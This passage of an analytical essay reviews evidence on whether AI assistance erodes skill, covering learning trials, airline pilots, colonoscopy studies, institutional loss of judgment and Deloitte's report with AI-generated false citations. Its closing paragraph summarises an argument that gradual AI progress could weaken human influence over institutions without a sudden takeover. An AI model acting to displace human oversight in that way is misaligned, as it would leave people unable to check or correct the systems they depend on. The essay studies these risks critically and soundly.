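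These results are compatible with those showing harm. The successful tutors were built for teaching, and LearnLM left the pupil with work to do. The assistants in the experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin would give a complete answer on request. A tool that writes case summaries is much more like those assistants, because the official using it wants a finished summary.

The trials also compared AI with different alternatives. Bastani's guarded tutor looked no better than a textbook after a teacher's lesson, whereas LearnLM looked good compared with a short written hint. In a Taiwanese programming course described by The Hechinger Report, a trial gave every student the same AI tutor and compared a personalised order of problems with a fixed one. Beginners gained most from the personalised order. The trial shows that teaching with AI can be improved, but it can't show whether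 students learned more than they would have without AI. The students were volunteers, many of them highly motivated.

### Longer periods and other kinds of work

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of using AI. The effect could fade overnight or build up over years, and Liu and colleagues say their results cannot show which. But according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), students in one trial who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

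Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for effects of AI in several years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They could not see who used AI, so they compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that students had to solve by manipulating a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. In supervised tests, students did not speed up on word problems, so it is unlikely that they had simply become more efficient.

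The students seem to have learned less. In supervised college placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who once had a 60% chance of answering correctly would now have about a 53% chance. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2% to 44%. The study times and test results also come from separate datasets, so they don't show that the students who hurried were the ones who learned less. But nobody told these students to use AI, and the pattern over three years is what we would expect from the short experiments.

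Fractions and logic puzzles are also very different from policy analysis, because they have right answers and a few minutes' practice can improve performance. An official deciding how far illness should excuse arrears needs knowledge built up over many cases, and may not find out for months whether a decision was sound. Some questions in the reading test came closest to this work in Liu's experiments. Participants read opposing short texts on subjects such as bus lanes and library fines, then worked out how one author would answer the other. People who had used AI did worse on these questions, but they chose from four options, which is easier than writing the reply. Essay writing is somewhat closer to an analyst's job. A study by Fan and colleagues, also covered in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, found that students wrote better essays with ChatGPT's help but did not gain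 more knowledge of the subject.

### Never-skilling and junior analysts

People who miss enough practice may never acquire a skill at all. Researchers call this never-skilling, as distinct from deskilling, which is the loss of a skill a person already had. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 article by Ke and others on the danger of never-skilling in medical training. None of the experiments fully demonstrates it, since a programmer who did badly on the Trio quiz could still learn Trio the following week. Never-skilling would take years of missed practice in a job where nobody made sure the person caught up.

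Junior analysts are most exposed to this risk. Suppose two officials in the housing department rely on the same AI summaries. One spent ten years reading whole files and finds it odd that a landlord waited four months before complaining about missed rent, so she opens the file and finds a letter in which the landlord agreed to wait. The other joined last month, has only ever read summaries, and sees nothing odd. Both can process the same number of appeals, but only the experienced official can check the system. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County who noticed faulty scores had also learned their job before the tool arrived.

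Junior staff also have the strongest reasons to use AI. Shen and Tamkin reviewed productivity research and found that less experienced workers tend to gain the most from AI. A newcomer who copies a good AI summary looks as competent as one who could have written it, and a newcomer with a deadline has little reason to write it without AI. If the department also hires fewer juniors because AI does their work, fewer people will have the chance to learn that work.

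Newcomers may no longer need to learn to summarise files, much as few accountants need to add long columns by hand. With AI, they might see ten times as many cases and develop good judgment from the variety. None of the experiments tested this, but the results on debugging suggest that people can handle a lot of finished work without learning to find the mistakes in it.

To detect never-skilling, the department would need to compare the newcomer's unaided work with that of others who had trained without AI. Testing only the newcomer, before and after a year of AI use, would not reveal it, because the newcomer could score badly both times, or improve a little, and still be far behind where a year of ordinary practice would have led.

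## Whether experienced professionals lose skill

A housing official who spent ten years reading whole files can spot a bad summary. If she reads only summaries for the next five years, she may lose that ability. Psychologists worried about this kind of loss, called deskilling, in factories decades before AI systems could summarise a file.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how automation left industrial operators with two jobs, watching the automatic controls and taking over when the controls failed. Taking over requires manual skill and enough knowledge to diagnose the fault, and Bainbridge argued that both fade without use. A skilled operator may become a beginner again after a long period of only watching. Operators also take over mainly when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. At one automated plant, night-shift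 operators switched the process back to manual control unless managers were there to stop them.

Bainbridge thought that people acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and that they recall it more easily the more often they use it. Automated plants at the time still had supervisors who had learned by running the process manually, but later generations would not have that experience.

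Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Those who ran a process manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who steps in suddenly lacks this picture even if their skills are intact. Similarly, an official who opens a case file after months of reading summaries may be slow at first without having lost any ability.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" argues that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise. The paper argues from earlier research and does not measure how much skill anyone lost.

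### What pilots remembered

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. They switched off different parts of the automation in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and recorded the pilots' mistakes.

The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer. Yet during arrival and approach, neither the level of automation nor recent practice was significantly associated with how well they kept to their assigned course, speed and altitude. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed 38% of the time.

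Casner and colleagues found that pilots had trouble working out where they were and what to do next when they navigated by radio beacons instead of the flight computer. All 16 pilots had learned the method thoroughly, but none had practised it recently. They missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet. When the computer handled the navigation, the average misses were under 1,000 feet. Errors of several thousand feet suggest that the pilots had lost track of the plan, not that they couldn't hold the aircraft level. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". The pilots also had trouble recognising faulty instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the warnings.

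About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time with both the autopilot and flight director off. How much their minds wandered while they used automation was associated with their performance on the navigation and fault-finding tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing.

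The study had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group, so its result may only reflect that navigating by beacon is harder than steering. An older experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), which Casner and colleagues describe, makes that explanation less likely. Pilots in that experiment trained until they were proficient, spent four months without flying and then took the tests again. Their hand skills lasted well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to track the aircraft's position got significantly worse. However, those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots supervise the automation every working day.

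### A fall in detection in Poland

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the live video as the doctor works.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors did not choose which patients to examine with it. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without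 AI in the three months or so before the tool arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The main result, from the 1,443 examinations in the first two rows, is that detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). A fall of this size matters to patients because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers.

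The last row makes the result harder to interpret. A combined analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raised detection by about 8 points. In Poland, detection with AI was slightly lower than before AI arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps the doctors had become less watchful and the tool made up for only part of the loss, or perhaps something else changed that winter and lowered detection whether the tool was on or off. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, so it doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations.

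### Rival explanations

Age alone can't explain the fall in adenoma detection. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, since their median age was 59, compared with 62 before, and adenomas are much more common in older people. But doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to account for the fall, far more than a three-year change in the median suggests. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced.

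Patients could also have differed in ways that the records did not capture. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed appointments for people on their waiting lists. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers such differences a major concern and notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

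That missing figure matters because the doctors were much busier after AI was introduced, with examinations in the study rising from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that tiredness or shorter examinations could have lowered detection. This would also fit the disappointing results with AI, since the workload was the same on those days.

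A comparison of two adjacent periods also cannot show whether detection was already falling. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time for reasons other than AI. But Osmani uses almost the same point against them, and questions whether doctors with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months. The doctors averaged only about 39 AI-assisted examinations each in the period analysed, compared with the thousands of examinations they had done before.

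The centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues mention that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That may explain why detection fell more at some centres than others, but it would explain the overall fall only if the first period had been unusually good across the four centres. The result also depends heavily on a few doctors. Detection fell by 15.1 points among the five women and by 2.9 points among the 14 men, whose change was not statistically significant.

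Another objection seems weaker. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that neither the average number of adenomas found per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which they find difficult to reconcile with real skill loss. But adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20%, which is almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, and the result was not significant because the estimate was less precise. Advanced adenomas are often larger, so a less watchful doctor would probably miss the small ones first.

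If AI did cause the fall, a change of habit seems more likely than a loss of knowledge. In an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes moved over less of the image when a detection tool was running. Doctors who get used to waiting for a marker may keep waiting when the tool is off. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" and suggest that doctors may have paid less attention to each frame and more to exposing the whole bowel wall. Nobody measured whether they did. A habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, but a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient in either case. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

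### Later studies in Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure is easier to record than the adenoma rate because it needs no laboratory test, but it depends on doctors' estimates of polyp size.

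| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. The apparent rise among the less experienced doctors mostly reflects a change in who did the examinations. The three doctors with the lowest initial detection rates did 299 of the group's 678 examinations in the first phase, but only 56 of 476 in the last.

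The result is reassuring but does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval extends from a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland, to a rise of two or three. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, and some participants disliked the tool's sound alerts. If the experienced doctors never came to rely on the tool, removing it would have had little effect on their performance. The less experienced doctors did benefit from AI, but they were still learning, and the last phase came about 17 months after the first on average. Because the trial had no group that never used AI, it can't show whether they would have improved more without it.

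*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years. The hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The analysis matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. A running tally of each group's results tracked whether detection drifted above or below an acceptable level. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change.

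*Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports from the same study that overall detection was 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without. These doctors did not lose their unaided skill while the tool was helping them. But they could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss, and they all worked at the same hospital. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the findings reassuring but notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

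A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection...* (2026), reports that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group examined without AI, and also found more large adenomas. The letter suggests that the tool may distract doctors with trivial growths. This comparison measures the effect of AI while it is in use, so it is not evidence of deskilling, but it casts doubt on whether the adenoma detection rate still measures the skill that matters most.

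Unaided detection fell in Poland but showed no clear decline in Norway or Japan. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the Norwegian data are compatible with a modest loss. Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that any effect may fade once doctors stop using AI, since the Norwegian doctors had stopped while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. But this can't explain the Japanese result, because the hospital there measured unaided detection while AI was still running in other rooms. The results could instead differ because of the tools, the doctors or Poland's unusual winter. Together, the three studies make a large, lasting loss among experienced endoscopists look unlikely, at least when they still do many examinations unaided.

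### Why a short study can miss a slow loss

A simple model can illustrate how skill might fade when people hand over more of their work. Let S be a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and r the share of the work they give to the AI system. After each period, their skill becomes:

S(t+1) = S + a(1 − r)(1 − S) − d r S

The middle term is what the person gains from the work they still do, and it shrinks as they approach full skill. The last term is what they lose through disuse. In this example, the rates of gain and loss are a = 0.10 and d = 0.02. Both values are invented, so the results illustrate a pattern and do not predict what will happen to anyone.

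Skill settles at the level where gains and losses cancel out:

long-run S = a(1 − r) ÷ [a(1 − r) + d r]

If the person hands over half the work, this gives 0.05 ÷ 0.06, or 0.83. If they hand over nine-tenths, it gives 0.01 ÷ 0.028, or 0.36. Suppose someone has settled at the first level and then begins to hand over nine-tenths of the work:

| Periods after the change | Skill |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 |
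| 3 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 0.44 |
| Long run | 0.36 |

After three periods, skill has fallen by about 4 points out of an eventual 48. If a period is a month, a three-month study would cover only a twelfth of the eventual loss. If adenoma detection were proportional to skill, a rate of 28.4% would drop by about 1.3 points, to 27.1%. The Polish study's margin of error was about 4.5 points either way, so a drop that small would probably not be statistically significant in a study of that size, and readers might conclude that the tool was safe.

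With these numbers, a fall as large as the Polish one would take about 16 periods. A different value of d could make the fall faster, so this is not evidence against the Polish result. But it shows that a sudden drop and a slow decline would be different problems, and that we would learn little about one by finding the other.

The timing of a test can also affect whether it detects a loss. In the model, someone who has lost those first 4 points regains them after two periods of doing everything unaided, while someone who has fallen to 0.36 needs about 13 periods to recover. The last phase of the Norwegian trial also gave doctors practice, so they could have recovered from a small loss while the researchers were still measuring it.

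Among other simplifications, the model treats skill as a single quantity, although Casner's pilots kept some skills better than others, and it assumes that people learn nothing from the AI system's work. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, present a more elaborate version that separates reasoning ability from accumulated knowledge and allows AI to improve or harm both. They stress that irreversible decline caused by AI remains a hypothesis.

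### From polyps and cockpits to case files

Judging an eviction appeal is more open-ended than finding a polyp. A doctor looking for polyps repeats a narrow visual task thousands of times, and a laboratory can confirm what the doctor removed. An official judging an appeal has to decide what to look for, piece together letters and medical notes, and weigh considerations that have no agreed common measure. In *Augmentation or erosion*, Sánchez (2026) reviews research on AI in medicine and finds that AI affects performance differently in the two types of work. AI improved doctors' performance on detection tasks, but in the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that the review found, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. That was one trial with a model that is now old. Still, if AI affects aided performance differently in the two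 types of work, it may well affect unaided skill differently too.

The tools also take over different amounts of work. A doctor using a polyp detector still watches the same video, and the Polish and Japanese doctors did roughly half of their examinations without it. A summary can replace an official's reading entirely, and a department may attach one to every file. In the model, r, the share of work handed over, would be at most about 0.5 for those doctors but could be close to 1 for the official. This is one reason to expect officials to lose more skill than endoscopists. Another is slow feedback, because an official who seldom learns whether a decision was sound gains less from each case read unaided.

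The flying study is a closer match, although it is older and smaller. The skills pilots retained least well were keeping track of a changing situation, deciding what came next and noticing when an instrument was wrong, much as an official has to notice that a summary doesn't fit the rest of a case. Some of the navigation tasks used methods that pilots rarely need any more, and losing those skills may do little harm. Being unable to recognise a failed instrument is more serious, because pilots need that skill when the automation stops working.

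There is also evidence that handing work to a tool need not weaken people's skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Those studies covered students rather than experienced professionals, and people using a calculator still decide what to calculate. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might be different because it can also do the composing, but they consider this untested. Even in software engineering, where professionals have adopted AI heavily, they found no experiment showing deskilling, only industry usage data and programmers' own reports.

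Experienced officials may therefore lose some parts of their judgment and keep others. If an AI system reads all the files, an official who talks to tenants and landlords every week will still practise weighing illness against unpaid rent, but will get almost no practice at searching a file for a letter that nobody has mentioned. The pilots' results suggest that the searching skill is more at risk, though nobody seems to have tested this with officials.

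## How an institution loses the ability to judge for itself

Suppose the housing department has 20 officials, all of whom learned the job by reading whole files. It then switches to AI summaries. Each year a fifth of the staff leave, and the newcomers who replace them only ever work from summaries. If experienced and new staff are equally likely to leave, the number of officials who can judge an appeal from the file after t years will be about:

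20 × 0.8^t

That is about seven officials after five years and two after ten. The department gradually loses the ability to read files because the officials who have it leave and their replacements never learn it, even though none of the original 20 gets any worse at it. The example assumes that people who start on summaries never learn to read a file, which nobody has shown over a period of years.

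Some of what a department knows exists only because people work together. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, argue that AI systems erode the expertise of courts, universities and other civic bodies. They point out that when one employee takes over from another, the newcomer learns how the job works by talking to the other and adapts that knowledge to new circumstances. If an AI system takes over instead, that conversation doesn't happen. In *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well*, Šucha (2026), a former head of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a ministry or court as accumulated human judgment, such as knowing which argument will persuade a minister or which line in a budget hides a problem. Šucha thinks that people rarely write this kind of knowledge down and that a single round of budget cuts can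 destroy it.

These arguments suggest a chain of events. Officials start working from the AI's draft and spend less time reviewing it, while output figures stay good. Managers then cut junior posts and second opinions, records increasingly use the system's categories, and eventually nobody can contest the system or replace its supplier. The evidence for the early steps is fairly good, but it is thin for the later ones.

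### From AI draft to quick review

An AI system saves an official the most time if the official edits its draft instead of starting from scratch. Experiments suggest that the draft then influences the result, as biased autocomplete suggestions influenced people's opinions. But these experiments tested only individuals. In an institution, a summary may pass through a briefing, a manager and a committee before anyone decides. Someone along the way might open the file and find the landlord's letter, or everyone might assume that someone else had already read the file.

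Šucha considers AI safe for screening sources and for making forecasts that can soon be checked against events, but not for drafting the options in a minister's briefing. The wording of those options affects which policies seem possible, and no later result will show that the wording was wrong. This fits the evidence on framing, although a minister who already wants a particular policy is unlikely to forget it just because a draft leaves it out.

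Reviews may also get shorter over time, though this is less certain. Reviewers in the Scottish consultation trial spent a median of 23 seconds per answer, but that figure comes from a single point in time. Quotas could make short reviews permanent. If officials with summaries decide twice as many appeals, managers may come to expect twice as many, and even an official who is willing to check the whole file will fall behind by doing so.

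Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues also give time pressure a central role in their theory of how generative AI affects the practical wisdom that managers gain from experience (described in the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully*, 2026). According to the theory, managers who hand too much of their thinking to AI gradually lose abilities related to knowledge ("epistemic de-skilling"), and this is most likely when they are short of time. Managers who have to justify their decisions may instead use AI to challenge their own assumptions and improve their judgment ("epistemic up-skilling").

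These are predictions, and the experiments on chatbots and puzzles support one better than the other. A deadline barely changed how often people adopted wrong answers, while rewards with immediate feedback led people to reject far more of them. Winning a few cents is very different from explaining a decision to a board, but both give people a reason to care whether the answer is right.

Accountability can also push people to follow a system's advice. Kentucky judges probably followed the state's bail recommendations partly because these shielded them from blame. Managers who answer only for results may likewise find it safest to follow the system. They seem more likely to use their own judgment if they have to explain their reasoning, since "the system recommended it" is then a poor answer.

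Lindebaum also suggests that when AI systems have difficulty explaining their answers, managers may be prompted to fill the gaps themselves. They can only do this if they notice the gaps, and a fluent explanation can hide them.

### What output figures leave out

Šucha's main claim is that an institution gets no warning of its own decline, because it measures how many cases it handles and how quickly, and AI maintains both. The Turkish students who practised with a plain chatbot showed the same pattern. Their practice scores rose while their exam scores fell.

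Evaluations of AI assistants in government have mostly reported time saved, user satisfaction or output quality. Šucha cites a UK trial in which an assistant saved 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes a day each. The Japanese survey of ministry staff covered satisfaction and time saved. The Scottish and Australian trials of AI summaries and sorting tools assessed the quality of the output. These figures don't show how well staff work without the tool or what they did with the time they saved.

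An evaluation of a new tool is unlikely to find a large loss of skill, because staff have not used the tool for long. But it is a good time to record how well they work without it. A department that skips this step will have no baseline if it starts to worry about lost skills five years later.

The claim about missing warnings is strongest for measures of speed and volume, but managers would notice if courts overturned more and more of the housing department's decisions. Some errors would never reach court, because a tenant who never learns that the summary left out a letter has no reason to sue. Still, departments with auditors, appeal bodies or well-resourced opponents should get some warning.

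Good figures also can't be evidence of decline if they are compatible with both a healthy department and a declining one. Šucha's essay asserts that AI is already causing institutions to lose their judgment, but it relies on arguments about incentives and the history of automation, without measurements from an institution that has declined. *The silent accumulation*, a related paper by Šucha, is explicitly a theoretical framework. It compares "low-risk" AI systems to pollutants whose effects add up, and proposes measuring people's exposure by its frequency, duration and intensity, the variety of systems and the stage of life at which it occurs.

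The comparison with pollution shows a gap in regulation, because the European Union's AI Act assesses systems one at a time, while an official may use a dozen of them in a day. But while scientists can often estimate how much harm a given dose of a pollutant does, nobody has comparable estimates for AI summaries. Adding up a department's exposure would therefore not yet show how much judgment it had lost.

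### The dependency index

Šucha proposes a remedy, a dependency index, that would make the claim testable. An institution would regularly test how well its people perform without the AI system and track the gap between that and their performance with it.

The gap alone could mislead. The hypothetical scores below show the share of appeals in which officials find every important fact.

| Situation | Aided | Unaided | Gap |
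|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Third year, better AI and equally skilled staff | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Third year, same AI and less skilled staff | 80% | 55% | 25 points |

The gap grows by 15 points in both later cases, but staff have lost skill in only one, so a department should publish the unaided score as well as the gap. A large gap is useful to know about even if nobody has lost skill, because it indicates how much worse decisions would become if the system failed.

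An average score can also hide whether an institution can still check its AI system. If only two of a department's 20 officials can find a missing letter, the average will be low, but the department can still check the system as long as those two get the right files. If both leave, the department will lose that ability, but the average will barely change. The index would have to record how many people can do each essential task and how soon they are likely to leave.

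Managers might train staff for the test to improve their scores. That would be a problem for most targets, but here the training would restore much of the ability the index is supposed to protect, provided the test used realistic files.

### Junior posts and second opinions

If the UK figure applied to the housing department, its 20 officials would together save 520 minutes a day, more than one person's working day. A manager with a budget to cut could remove a post without reducing output. Šucha expects junior posts to go first because AI can most easily match their output, but those are the posts where people learn to judge. Nobody's performance targets include whether the department could work without the system in five years.

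Some evidence suggests that employers are making such cuts. Martins (2026), in *Businesses cutting jobs for AI risk undermining future talent*, reports that businesses admit to using AI to help reduce headcount, and warns that future skills are at risk. *Technology cannot replace trust* (Civil Service World, 2026) criticises an "AI-enabled" restructure at the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Neither source shows that an organisation lost the ability to judge as a result. That remains an inference from research on how people learn, and a department could avoid the problem by cutting other posts and keeping its junior ones.

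The effect of losing a second opinion is easier to calculate. Suppose each official who reads the file has a 70% chance of noticing the landlord's letter.

| How the department decides | Chance that nobody notices the letter |
|---|---|
| Two officials read the file separately | 9% |
| One official reads the file | 30% |
| Two officials read a summary that omits the letter | 100% |

The 9% is 0.3 × 0.3, which assumes the two officials make mistakes independently. Colleagues with the same training probably share some blind spots, so the true figure would be higher. But the officials are equally skilled in every row, and only the department's procedure changes. On paper, the last row still looks like a second opinion because two people signed the decision.

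Any estimate of how often public bodies have dropped second opinions because of AI would be a guess. Hartzog and Silbey argue that losing them would matter because employees who object put their careers at stake, whereas an AI system risks nothing by disagreeing and has no standing to challenge a decision. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false and refused to pass it on. His case supports keeping people who know enough to doubt a machine. It is weaker evidence that automation removes such people, since Petrov was himself working with an automated warning system.

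### Records that keep only the system's categories

If nobody had corrected the Scottish consultation tool's labels, an official searching the results a year later would have found many answers filed under "No Reason Given" even though the respondents had given reasons. In the housing department, people who could not manage by phone might appear in the records only as "accessibility concerns". A new official who wanted to question that category would have to know that the original letters existed and read them.

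The problem would get worse if the department used these records to train or test its next AI system, because the new system would learn the old one's categories. Child-welfare scores already have a similar limitation, because they predict removals from the home and not harm. Language models' categories may gradually take over whole archives, but this is conjecture. Keeping the original documents is a cheap way for departments to prevent it, but it only works if someone reads them.

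People can lose track of the rules behind decisions as well as the facts. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of an insurer that uses an AI filter to decide which medical bills to cover. A patient who is refused may never learn whether the insurer had a good reason. Staff can also lose track of the reasons for a rule. If the housing department's instructions tell the system to treat arrears of more than three months as serious, officials may eventually forget that a manager chose that cut-off and could change it. With a written policy, officials can at least look up the cut-offs, even those that nobody can justify any more.

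### Contesting or replacing the supplier

To contest an AI system, people need both access to how it works and the skill to find its faults. Stimson Center's *Don’t Tread on Me* describes a case in which people lacked access. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge to COMPAS, a privately owned tool that predicts reoffending, although it acknowledged that the tool was opaque. The case does not show that anyone had lost the ability to assess a defendant.

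The Stimson Center proposes that US federal law require an identifiable person to review life-altering AI decisions and record the reasons for accepting or rejecting them. Agencies would also have to publish lists of the AI systems they use, with each system's criteria, known limitations and routes of appeal. These measures would improve access, but they would help less if the reviewer had only ever worked from summaries, because the recorded reasons would probably come from the summary too.

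Replacing a supplier also takes skill. When the current contract runs out, the housing department might ask three companies to summarise the same 100 files. An official who can read the files will notice which company left out the letters. Without such a person, the department may compare the new summaries with the old ones, choose the company whose work looks most familiar, and so keep the old supplier's frame.

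Long contracts and incompatible records made it hard for public bodies to replace suppliers long before AI. A department that can't leave its AI supplier may be stuck for the same reasons. To show that lost judgment was the cause, someone would have to offer the department an affordable alternative and find that its staff could not assess it.

### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework. The system automatically penalises jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later, a journalist contacted the department about errors that a welfare academic had found in it.

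According to the journalist's email, which DEWR released, the report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that did not exist, one of them on five pages. The report also gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney and used it to support a point about software design, although it was about the conditions attached to welfare payments. The summary of a court case also contained errors.

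Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to summarise the case and to complete and format citations, and that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code. DEWR said Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors, and asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587. According to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), Deloitte refunded the instalment, and the whole contract was worth A$440,000.

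This was mainly a case of poor checking. Anyone with a library catalogue can find out that a book does not exist. Deloitte (2025) admitted in its apology that it had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes", which suggests that it had a way to catch the errors and did not use it. The misused article is a more serious sign, because a reviewer would have to read it to notice the problem. But the letters do not show whether anyone at Deloitte or the department tried to check the article and failed.

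The department hired Deloitte for independent advice, which even a very capable department has to get from outside, so the hiring also doesn't prove that it could no longer judge its own system. A better test would be to give the department's staff a similar report and time to study it, then count how many of the errors they find.

Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary in September and told DEWR that its findings and recommendations had not changed. This may be true, since much of the work was an analysis of computer code, but it implies that the false references had done little to support the findings. Readers tend to assume that somebody consulted the sources a report cites, which was not a safe assumption here. According to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page, a further corrected version replaced the September report in February 2026.

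The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did far more damage, but it is not a clear example of lost capacity either, because harsh laws and court rulings explain much of it.

### Whether decline is inevitable

Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue that AI erodes expertise, removes the occasions on which people reflect and disagree before a decision, and isolates colleagues from one another. In their view, even an institution that uses AI as well as possible is harmed, because staff get less practice and become less valued when the system is right, and somebody has to repair the damage when it is wrong.

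The argument covers only the harms. A correct summary may deprive an official of practice, but it may also get a sick tenant a decision in a week instead of three months. Some of the evidence is also narrower than the conclusion. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of "workslop", AI-generated work that creates extra work for its recipients. About half the recipients thought less of the sender's ability and 42% found the sender less trustworthy, but the study did not measure whether any institution was failing.

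Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey's article by asking what they are comparing AI with. Perlman objects that they describe institutions as they should work, while people who can't afford a lawyer may have to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. Perlman disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped draft the reply, though nearly all the points were Perlman's own. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Paul Horwitz thinks Perlman's question partly misses the article's emphasis on how people in institutions work together. But Horwitz adds that commitment to institutional roles and rules was already weakening before AI. Anyone who blames AI for an institution's decline therefore needs to know how fast the institution was declining beforehand.

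Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the broader argument that gradual improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden takeover. Institutions have had to take people's interests into account partly because they could not function without people. If AI can do the work, that pressure weakens. In the housing department, officials who think a new eviction policy is cruel can object, delay or resign. Managers have to take some notice because they need the staff, but they would not have to worry about an AI system resigning.

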